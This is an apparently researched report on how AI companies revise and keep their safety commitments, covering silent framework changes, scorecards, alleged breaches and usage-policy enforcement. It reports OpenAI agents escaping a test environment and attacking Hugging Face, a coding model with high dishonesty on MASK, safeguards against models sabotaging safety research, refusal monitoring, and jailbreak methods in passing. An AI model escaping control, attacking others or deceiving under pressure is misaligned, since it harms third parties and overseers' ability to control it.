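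| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
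| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

xAI made another 88 material changes in four revisions and published no account of any of them, so it has no rate.

The rates depend partly on the choice of unit. If a company relaxes five separate commitments and its changelog says in one line that it relaxed its reporting rules, the study can count five poorly described changes. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation using whole sections of a framework as the unit, and counted a section as announced if the account identified at least one change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

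### What the companies changed

Zhu traced 536 existing commitments across the twelve revisions. Companies kept 230 without material change. Of the 306 that changed materially, including xAI's, they weakened, removed or relocated another 230, or 75%. That share falls to 48% if the 173 new commitments are also counted as material changes.

One of DeepMind's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 applied it to a model that "can or has been used" to produce progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 applies it to a model that "has been used" to produce progress accelerating "from historical rates". DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, and Zhu coded this as a partial announcement of a weakening.

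The new wording drops the dated baseline, so an outsider can't tell which historical rates count. It also drops "2x", though DeepMind could reply that this was only an example, and the study's own rules treat examples as non-binding. The removal of "can" may matter more than either change. Read literally, the old threshold covered a model that was able to cause the acceleration, while the new one applies only after somebody has used the model to cause it.

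The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework said that the company would "continue to enable external research and government access" so that outsiders could test its models more deeply. Version 2 has only a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions the difference.

### Do companies describe weakenings less clearly?

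On the strict reading, 130 of 187 weakenings (70%), including removals and relocations, were silent, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, at 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to fail to mention a strengthening as a weakening, but they described the weakenings they did mention less clearly.

A standard significance test gives the strict gap a p-value of 0.022, but it treats every change as independent, when all the changes in one revision share the same account and probably the same few authors. A safer test compares weakenings with strengthenings within each revision, and weakenings were silent more often in seven of the eight. If either direction were equally likely in each revision, at least seven would go the same way about 7% of the time. Some of these comparisons rest on very few cases, such as the two commitments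 that OpenAI strengthened. The gap is suggestive, but data from a few more revisions could easily confirm or remove it.

Zhu considers two explanations from sociology. The innocent one comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, which found that specialisation can prevent anyone in an organisation from seeing everything it is doing. The people who write a changelog know which themes they meant to change, but they may lose track of which individual commitments changed. That would produce entries that name only a topic. But it wouldn't explain why weakened commitments get vaguer descriptions than strengthened ones.

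The less innocent explanation is that organisations give outsiders a tidied account, saying more about what they add than about what they loosen. Zhu thinks this fits the strict results better but draws no conclusion about intent, since changelog writers may just be proud of the new safeguards. Strengthened commitments may also be easier to describe, because a new safeguard often has a name, while a loosening can be many small edits that an author sums up as "less prescriptive". The lenient rates are nearly equal, so the study gives little support to the idea that companies systematically omit bad news from their accounts.

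### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic made the most material changes in a single revision when it updated its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 2.2 to 3.0 in February 2026. Of the 86 changes, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 were additions. Under the strict reading, 58 of the changes were silent, and 27 of those were silent under the lenient reading too.

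Anthropic announced the most important change, which was dropping its promise to unilaterally pause training or deployment if its safeguards fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that some of the old unilateral commitments became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it will "strive to advance". A reader of the announcement would have understood the general direction of the changes.

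The details were harder to find. In an account of more than 14,000 words, Anthropic never mentioned that it had dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It gave a new schedule for risk reports, every three to six months, but did not say that this replaced a rule requiring a full assessment once a model was notably stronger on risk-related tests. The old text set that threshold at a fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms.

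Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, cite the same revision as evidence that companies can change their frameworks more transparently, because Anthropic published its reasoning at length. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and closely examined revisions by xAI and DeepMind. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give qualified outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a changelog and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned that a commitment was badly designed or has just weakened it. They add that a company may tighten its internal practice while simplifying what it publishes.

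A list of changes therefore gives readers different information from an explanation of the reasons. Readers would learn from a list that DeepMind had dropped "2x", but only an explanation could show whether it had a good reason, such as finding that nobody could measure a doubling of AI progress reliably. With version 3.0, Anthropic gave readers a long explanation of the policy's new direction but left them to find many of the individual changes themselves.

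### What a redline shows

A redline is a marked-up copy that shows every difference between two versions. Anthropic is the only company in the study that publishes redlines, and it did so for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0. Because a redline shows every edit, any revision published with one automatically has a silent-change rate of zero under the study's definition.

Zhu tested this on the update from version 3.0 to 3.1, which contained five material changes. The redline marked all five, but the changelog and version-history note that Anthropic published alongside it clearly identified only three.

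Even so, the redline contained 15 edits and did not distinguish the six that were purely editorial from those that altered a commitment. Anthropic did not say in anything it published whether two of the five material changes made the commitment stronger or weaker. A redline is also most useful when little has changed. Anthropic restructured the policy between versions 2.2 and 3.0, so a redline of those versions might have consisted largely of crossed-out pages followed by new ones.

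When there is no redline, it is unclear which form of account works best. Prose announcements had a strict rate of 70% and itemised changelogs 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhu argues that the number of separate items matters more, because accounts with more items tended to have lower rates (a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). With eight revisions, this correlation could also be chance, and it shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes they had to cover.

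### How reliable are the rates?

The biggest weakness is that nobody except Zhu coded the changes independently. Anthropic's model Claude helped with the first pass through 710 commitments, and Zhu, who had designed the rules and knew the hypothesis, settled the disputed cases. The reliability checks also used Claude models. Of the 392 changes, 165 came from Anthropic's framework, so a check by other people, or at least by another company's model, would be valuable.

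Two further Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with the published codes on whether a change was material and on its direction. They agreed much less on whether the company had announced it. Agreement there was about 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is read much like kappa, and this is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

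The lenient rate also fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the rows on which the coders disagreed, mainly because many changes were recoded from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that companies clearly identify only a minority of material changes is therefore fairly secure, but the share they leave out entirely is much less certain.

The study has nothing to compare these rates with, and banks or drug companies might describe changes to their own rules just as poorly. It is also too small to show whether California's SB 53, which began requiring companies to justify material modifications in January 2026, has helped. The strict rate was 60% in three revisions before that requirement began and 67% in five revisions afterwards, but those revisions came from different mixes of companies.

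### Replaced and missing versions

All of this assumes that readers have both versions. Nine times, a company in the study replaced a framework file with a different one under the same version label, so two people could hold different documents with the same name. Eight of the replacements were harmless fixes, such as correcting a misspelled surname or a broken link.

The exception was Meta's. Its framework covered models that "match or" exceed the most advanced ones. The replacement, also called version 1.1, deleted "match or", so it no longer covered models that only equalled the most advanced ones. It also changed what would stop Meta from releasing a model, replacing "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario", a term the framework defines separately.

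Anthropic has a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the company published it just before SB 53 took effect, specifically to comply with that law. The framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu could find only the latest on the site that hosts it. According to the March 2026 entry, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models". Without the earlier text, a reader can't tell whether the tiers became stricter or looser.

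Having two documents also makes it harder to track a promise. The old Responsible Scaling Policy said that Anthropic expected its security audits to include testing by renowned independent experts. Version 3.0 omits this, while the compliance framework says more loosely that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic's account of the revision did not connect the two statements. Someone following only the policy would conclude that the commitment had gone, although a weaker form survives in the compliance framework.

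### How policy trackers work

Readers who want old versions usually depend on someone having saved them. Fourteen of the files in Zhu's collection came from the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages. Specialist trackers save policies more systematically. They typically download each document on a schedule, strip out menus and formatting, and compare the remaining text with the last saved copy. Software can mark the words that changed, but a person still has to decide whether the change matters and look for the company's explanation.

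Many archivists also compute a hash for each file, a short code that changes completely if even one letter of the file changes. Comparing hashes quickly shows whether a company has replaced a file under the same name, but not whether the change was a corrected typo or a deleted promise. Publishing the hash also lets other people confirm that they hold an identical copy. The hash doesn't prove that the company ever published that file, so copies from an independent archive are useful in a dispute.

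Open Terms Archive runs a collection of 56 documents from 12 generative AI services and checks them twice a day. The collection began in November 2025. It runs from a server in Bremen and records the terms that apply in the European Union, so it might miss a change made only for American customers. An older volunteer collection covered 141 documents from 48 services, but Open Terms Archive lists that collection's tracking as having ended on December 1, 2025. When a tracker stops, later versions may go unsaved, and nobody can capture them once the company has replaced them.

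The Applied Social Media Lab (2026) at Harvard University has built a broader tool, Transparency Hub, which holds more than 20,000 terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines from over 300 companies. The software finds and downloads new versions automatically, uses AI to check the quality of each copy, and lets users compare versions of one policy or the policies of different companies. The collection is strongest on ordinary consumer documents, which are only part of what someone checking an AI company needs.

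The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, runs the Watchtower dashboard, which logs changes to AI companies' safety policies, including unannounced ones, as well as apparent violations. In March 2025 the group noticed that Anthropic had deleted several commitments it had made with the Biden administration in 2023, apparently without notice, as OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The tracker had correctly detected a deletion but couldn't show whether the company had changed its mind, which Anthropic addressed in response to the publicity.

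Outsiders can also wrongly accuse a company of changing a commitment silently. In May 2025, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, reported that the company might have abandoned an early promise about ASL-4, one of its planned safety levels. The article later clarified that Anthropic's version-history page had not highlighted the change, but a redline linked from that page discussed it. A careful reader has to check every place where the company might have described a revision before calling it silent.

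### Changes to usage policies and model behaviour

The silent revision rates cover only safety frameworks. Usage policies change too, and a small edit can matter a great deal. AI Now Institute's *OpenAI quietly deletes ban on using ChatGPT for military and warfare* discusses OpenAI's removal of the words "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses. Anyone comparing the two versions could see the deletion but couldn't tell which military uses the company would now accept.

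Some evidence on similar documents comes from social media. Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026) classified policy updates at YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok in late 2025 by when and through which channel the company gave notice, and whether users could consent or opt out. It includes one update at each company to community guidelines, which say what users may and may not post and are the closest of these documents to an AI usage policy. TikTok announced its change a month ahead by email, in the app and in public. The other three companies changed their guidelines without advance notice, as when YouTube removed colloidal silver from its list of harmful substances. The researchers chose their examples to illustrate different kinds of notice, so these cases can't show how common unannounced changes are.

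A company can also change how its model behaves without editing any document. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly tests models on more than 400 social issues and records what they refuse to discuss. Tests of OpenAI and DeepSeek models detected changes in company policy, including some that the companies had not announced. These results need more interpretation than tracked changes to a document, because a model may start refusing a question after the company adopts a new rule or after retraining changes its behaviour by accident.

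## How often have outsiders caught AI companies breaking commitments?

A company can also break a promise without editing it. Some outsiders look for broken promises by scoring many companies against a list, while others examine a single release closely. The scorers cover far more companies, but their results depend heavily on how much each company chooses to publish.

### Scoring the White House commitments

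In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models before release, protecting model weights and helping people identify AI-generated content. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on their commitments.

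The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point if it had published something by the end of 2024 showing that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count.

The average score was 53.3%, though the figure ranges from 52% to 54% across versions of the abstract. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest at 13.3%.

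Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but this conflicts with its other results. No company met all three indicators for this commitment, so the five that scored above zero could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8%.

A zero doesn't mean that a company broke its promise, because silence also scored zero. Suppose that companies kept a share $c$ of their promises and published evidence for a share $d$ of the ones they kept. If the scorers never gave an undeserved point, the average score would be

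$$s = c \times d.$$

A score of 53% could mean that companies kept every promise and documented about half, or that they kept about half and documented all of those. On model weights, the share of promises kept could be anything from 17% to 100%.

Companies have a good reason to say little about their security, and only one of the eight commitments required them to report anything publicly. Wang and colleagues still argue that companies making such prominent public promises should show how they keep them. They also note that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

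Some points were undeserved, or at least generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, largely because companies without audio or image generators got the points automatically. The researchers also credited any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing. Meta therefore earned a point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

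The vague wording of the commitments made scoring harder. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, then the whole team settled the rest. Chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time, so their kappa score was about 0.5, close to the legal experts' score on their least clear privacy topic.

A reviewer with a less strict standard could judge similar facts more favorably. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, thought in 2024 that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. For example, the companies had promised to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta offered rewards but excluded jailbreaks, and Stein-Perlman thought the promise was worded loosely enough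 to allow this.

### What other graders measured

The safety frameworks that companies promised at the Seoul summit were due in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025) checked the 16 original signatories that month in its Seoul Commitment Tracker and found that most, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of the promise. Anyone can check whether a company published a framework by the deadline, but deciding whether it contains everything the company promised takes more judgement. The shortfalls can therefore range from a missing document to a disputed clause.

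The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades safety practice more broadly. The institute, which campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. It used public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, from risk assessment to whistleblowing, and the institute averaged their grades.

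Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was 0.02 below a C+, its grade in the previous edition. The institute had since added two indicators and a new reviewer, so the drop is weak evidence that OpenAI's practices got worse.

The Index records weakened promises, such as Anthropic's dropped pause commitment, but it doesn't count broken ones. A company can fail the Index because it promised almost nothing. DeepSeek and Mistral, for example, had published no safety framework to break.

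Graders also disagree about how to score a company when there is no evidence. Wang and colleagues scored a company's silence as zero. Some of the Index's reviewers found little to evaluate on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

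Another disagreement is about what a responsible company should do. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their model weights and let customers add their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Axios also noted that several of the reviewers are prominent critics of how companies are developing advanced AI. Readers can't tell how much this affected the results, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Stelling and colleagues, by contrast, published their reasoning for all 780 scores in their comparison of safety frameworks, but they graded what the frameworks said, not what companies did.

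The two scorecards that cover conduct have four companies in common, and both rank OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of Google, and Google ahead of Meta. This agreement is mild evidence that the rankings reflect real differences in conduct, but it could partly be because the higher-ranked companies publish more.

### xAI's honesty threshold

Accusations about a single release are easier to assess, and the clearest one concerns xAI. On August 20, 2025, the company published a framework that limited a model's dishonesty rate on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on AI Lab Watch, quotes the company's criterion for deploying a system as "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

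About a week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. Its model card (xAI's name for a system card) gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. AI Lab Watch noticed this, and Drew then reported it to a wider audience in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

xAI did not directly acknowledge a breach. It argued in the model card that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns", because it expected people to use the model for coding and not as a general assistant. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, replies that the risk of losing control may be greater with a coding agent, which takes actions as well as answering questions.

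Even if xAI was right about the risk, the criterion as quoted has no exception for coding models. The company's best defence may be that the introduction to xAI (2025) describes the thresholds as ones it "may utilize", which a lawyer could argue made the limit optional. Few readers would have understood it that way.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. That is under the limit, but on a test of 1,000 questions the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, so the score would not show that the model's true rate was below half.

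### OpenAI's Codex safeguards

The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is about what the company's Preparedness Framework requires. When OpenAI released the coding model in February 2026, it said in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that this was the first model it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project said that under the framework, a High rating also required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have those safeguards in place.

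OpenAI did have safeguards against a different danger, misuse by customers. According to its *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and diverted suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. Several outside readers, including the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

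Two things count against OpenAI. It published the clarification only with the release, so until then people had only the old wording to rely on. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was using substitute tests, so its claim to be exempt rested on its own judgement. Still, a disputed interpretation is a weaker basis for an accusation than a number that breaches a limit. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model is released.

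### Google's Deep Think update

On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models reason for longer. The company's Frontier Safety Framework called for new evaluations after an update that brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Version 3.0 of the framework applied at the time, because Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page dates the next version to April.

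The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The organisation behind the test verified the results, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026). But the comparison overstates the update's improvement, since any model would gain something from reasoning for longer. The previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline.

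When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had done additional safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model.

The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. Google's two replies are also compatible, because a company can consider its old evaluations sufficient and run more anyway. The passage Gallagher quotes requires Google to evaluate the model, not to publish the results. Outsiders could see that Google had published nothing new about the risks, but not whether it had done the evaluations.

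### Missing documents

When a company commits to publishing something, outsiders can sometimes catch a breach by checking its website. In May 2025, the Midas Project noticed that xAI had missed its own May 10 deadline for publishing a final safety framework, according to Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025). That spring, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson said on April 2 that one was "forthcoming", but Google still hadn't published it a week later, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025).

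A more consequential accusation of this kind followed in September 2026. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53, promising to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's finding that the system cards for the three major releases since then, including GPT-6 Astra, included no tiers.

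OpenAI said it was confident it was complying with the law, and that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. It had rated the models under that framework. However, the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, one of the four categories in the newer document. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but that would be no defence if the framework commits it to publishing them, as the Midas Project maintains.

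### What officials have done

None of these accusations is known to have led to an official penalty. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 before SB 53 took effect, so the law could not have applied. The company has since published a new framework, which xAI (2025) says complies with the law, and breaking that framework could lead to a fine. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta said it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

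Bonta did act after a more visible failure. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Bonta opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16.

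The suit is partly about broken promises. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. On the first page, he cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and don't depend on its narrow definition of a reportable incident.

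No court has tested these claims yet. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this on their own. Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, so even an official with legal powers may struggle to get a full account.

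### Cases that needed insiders

Some failures can't be detected from anything a company publishes. One of the White House commitments was to red-team models before release, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. In 2024 an OpenAI whistleblower told the *Washington Post* that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," the person said.

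The pledge set no minimum length for the tests, so OpenAI may still have complied with its wording. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming. They had excluded leaks to treat companies equally, so a rushed test could score as well as a careful one.

OpenAI's pledge of computing power was also impossible to check from outside. In July 2023 the company promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024. People familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* that the team had never received anything near that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Because the promise set no yearly amounts, OpenAI could have argued that most of the computing power was still to come, at least until it closed the team.

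That same month, Vox revealed that few former employees had been speaking up because OpenAI made departing staff sign an agreement never to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's equity, and OpenAI released former employees from the terms. This was a hidden practice more than a clear breach of a published commitment, but it discouraged the people best placed to report breaches.

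In August 2025 Reuters published parts of a leaked Meta document containing internal rules for its chatbots. The rules allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the examples in it were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and removed them. Wang and colleagues had given Meta its point for protecting children based on evidence from before the leak, and they could not have learned of these rules from Meta's website.

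Most companies still give staff little published assurance that they can report such things safely. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on how the company would investigate a report. Reviewers also judged that several companies, including OpenAI and Meta, had not lived up to their policies, and criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from disparaging it.

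### How eleven cases came to light

| How the case came to light | Cases |
|---|---|
| An outsider compared a promise with the company's own results or statements | xAI's honesty threshold, OpenAI's Codex safeguards, Google's Deep Think update |
| An outsider noticed that a document or rating was missing | xAI's late framework, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, OpenAI's risk tiers |
| An insider spoke out or leaked a document | OpenAI's GPT-4o testing, exit agreements and computing pledge, Meta's chatbot rules |
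| The victim noticed | OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face |

The table lists prominent cases, not a random sample, and some of them may not be breaches. It can't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many broken commitments have stayed hidden. It also can't show which detection method works best, because watchdogs announce their findings and leaks make headlines, while a customer who notices a breach and complains privately to the company would probably never appear in the table.

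## Can outsiders tell whether a usage policy is enforced?

None of those eleven cases involved a company letting a customer break its usage policy. That may be because companies enforce these policies well, or because outsiders can rarely see when they don't.

Suppose a customer uses a chatbot to compile files on people who attended a protest. Anyone can read the usage policy to see whether it bans this, and anyone with an account can ask the model for something similar and see whether it refuses. But usually only the company knows whether it noticed the customer, and only the company and the customer know whether it sent a warning, closed the account or did nothing.

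### What the policies forbid

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the usage policies that 30 AI developers had in April 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, OpenAI's contained 46, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates contained six. Bans on misinformation and harassment were the most common, each appearing in 26 policies. Only seven policies explicitly mentioned weapons, and only seven mentioned surveillance.

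The counts measure what companies spelled out, not how strict they were. All 30 policies also banned illegal content, which covers a great deal that they didn't list. Bans on the same subject can also differ. For example, Google banned "tracking or monitoring people without their consent", while the research institute AI2 specifically banned "military surveillance".

A company may also give up little by banning a long list of uses. Developers that let anyone download their model's weights banned 24.5 uses on average, compared with 20 for those that kept the weights private. This may be partly because many of the first group used standard licences with long lists of restrictions. But Klyman also suggests that a developer gives up less by banning a use if it can't enforce the ban against individual users anyway.

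Klyman could establish all of this from published documents. Enforcement was much harder to study because developers alone decided what counted as acceptable use and rarely disclosed how they enforced their rules.

### What the models refuse

Companies train their models to refuse many of the requests that their usage policies ban, so outsiders can learn something about enforcement by testing for refusals. Dai and colleagues built a monitoring system, AI Watchman, that does this about every two weeks. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 401 topics from the Pew Research Center's list of social issues and 20 topics that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. The system sends each page to the models with the instruction "repeat after me" and counts how often they refuse. The text of the pages stays the same, so a change in the refusal rate should come from the model or from chance.

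In 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and its successor GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek's Chinese model refused about 2.5% of all the English pages but 31% of those on topics censored in China. GPT-5 refused 0.4% of the pages on those topics.

Two of the unannounced changes it detected concerned Israel and abortion. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, but GPT-5's did not rise. In the following days, refusals of pages about abortion rose from zero to 20% (two pages) on GPT-5, and then to 30% on GPT-4.1.

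With so few pages, chance is a serious worry, because a model can answer a question one day and refuse it the next. If a model refuses a page with probability $p$ every time, two successive tests will disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p).$$

When $p$ is 0.75, that comes to 37.5%, so a single page will often seem to change when nothing has. Dai and colleagues therefore sent GPT-4.1 some of the pages another 100 times each. It explicitly refused the newly flagged page "Abortion" 88 times and failed to repeat the text in the other 12 runs. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although that page had passed the regular tests. It never refused a control page about skilled workers. The researchers concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased, which seems right, but they could only guess why. A Texas bill on abortion medication was in the news that week, but that is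 weak evidence of a deliberate change.

The models' stated reasons for refusing don't help much. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, citing its length, yet it repeated longer articles in more than 380 cases. The headline refusal rates also leave out evasive answers, in which a model changes or omits text without saying so, so GPT-5's low rate may partly reflect subtler refusals.

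AI Watchman is good evidence about what models will output but much weaker evidence about whether a company enforces its usage policy, partly because repeating a Wikipedia article seldom breaks such a policy. Most of the refusals it records are probably of requests that usage policies allow.

Outsiders could test enforcement more directly by sending forbidden requests, but a refusal would still show only that the model blocked one wording, and real offenders can try again. Klyman cites studies in which people got past safety filters by writing in uncommon dialects or appealing to authority, and others in which customers removed a model's safety training by training it further. An answer wouldn't prove that enforcement failed either, since the company may spot the conversation later and close the account.

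Many rules also depend on who is asking and why. A request to match names with home addresses looks the same whether it comes from a wedding planner or the secret police. The model may be unable to tell them apart, so the company would have to find out who its customer is.

Researchers could test enforcement directly by opening accounts, breaking a rule on purpose and seeing what happens. But most companies' terms prohibit jailbreaking, and Klyman cites a review of seven major developers in which none fully exempted researchers from its policy. The results would also apply only to small, new accounts, and a company might treat a customer that pays it millions of dollars quite differently.

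### What happens to customers who break the rules

Companies disclose less about whether they enforce their usage policies than about almost anything else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Companies disclosed the least about the data and computing power they used in training, and about how people use their models after release and the effects of that use.

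The fall partly reflects new indicators and newly added companies, but most of the companies that the Index scored in 2024 also did worse. OpenAI lost 14 points and Anthropic five. In the 2024 edition, several companies explained for the first time how they enforced their usage policies, after the researchers asked them to submit reports. This suggests that companies sometimes withhold such information only because nobody has asked for it. For the 2025 edition, the researchers had to compile the reports on six companies themselves, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

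Anthropic publishes some enforcement figures every six months. The table combines *Platform Security* (2025) with three later editions: *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its January 2026 and July 2026 updates. The appeals figure for late 2025 is the one No AI Lockout, a campaign by banned users, quotes from Anthropic.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
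| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. The published figures don't show whether Anthropic had more users, more rule-breakers or better detection, or whether a few people opened accounts in bulk.

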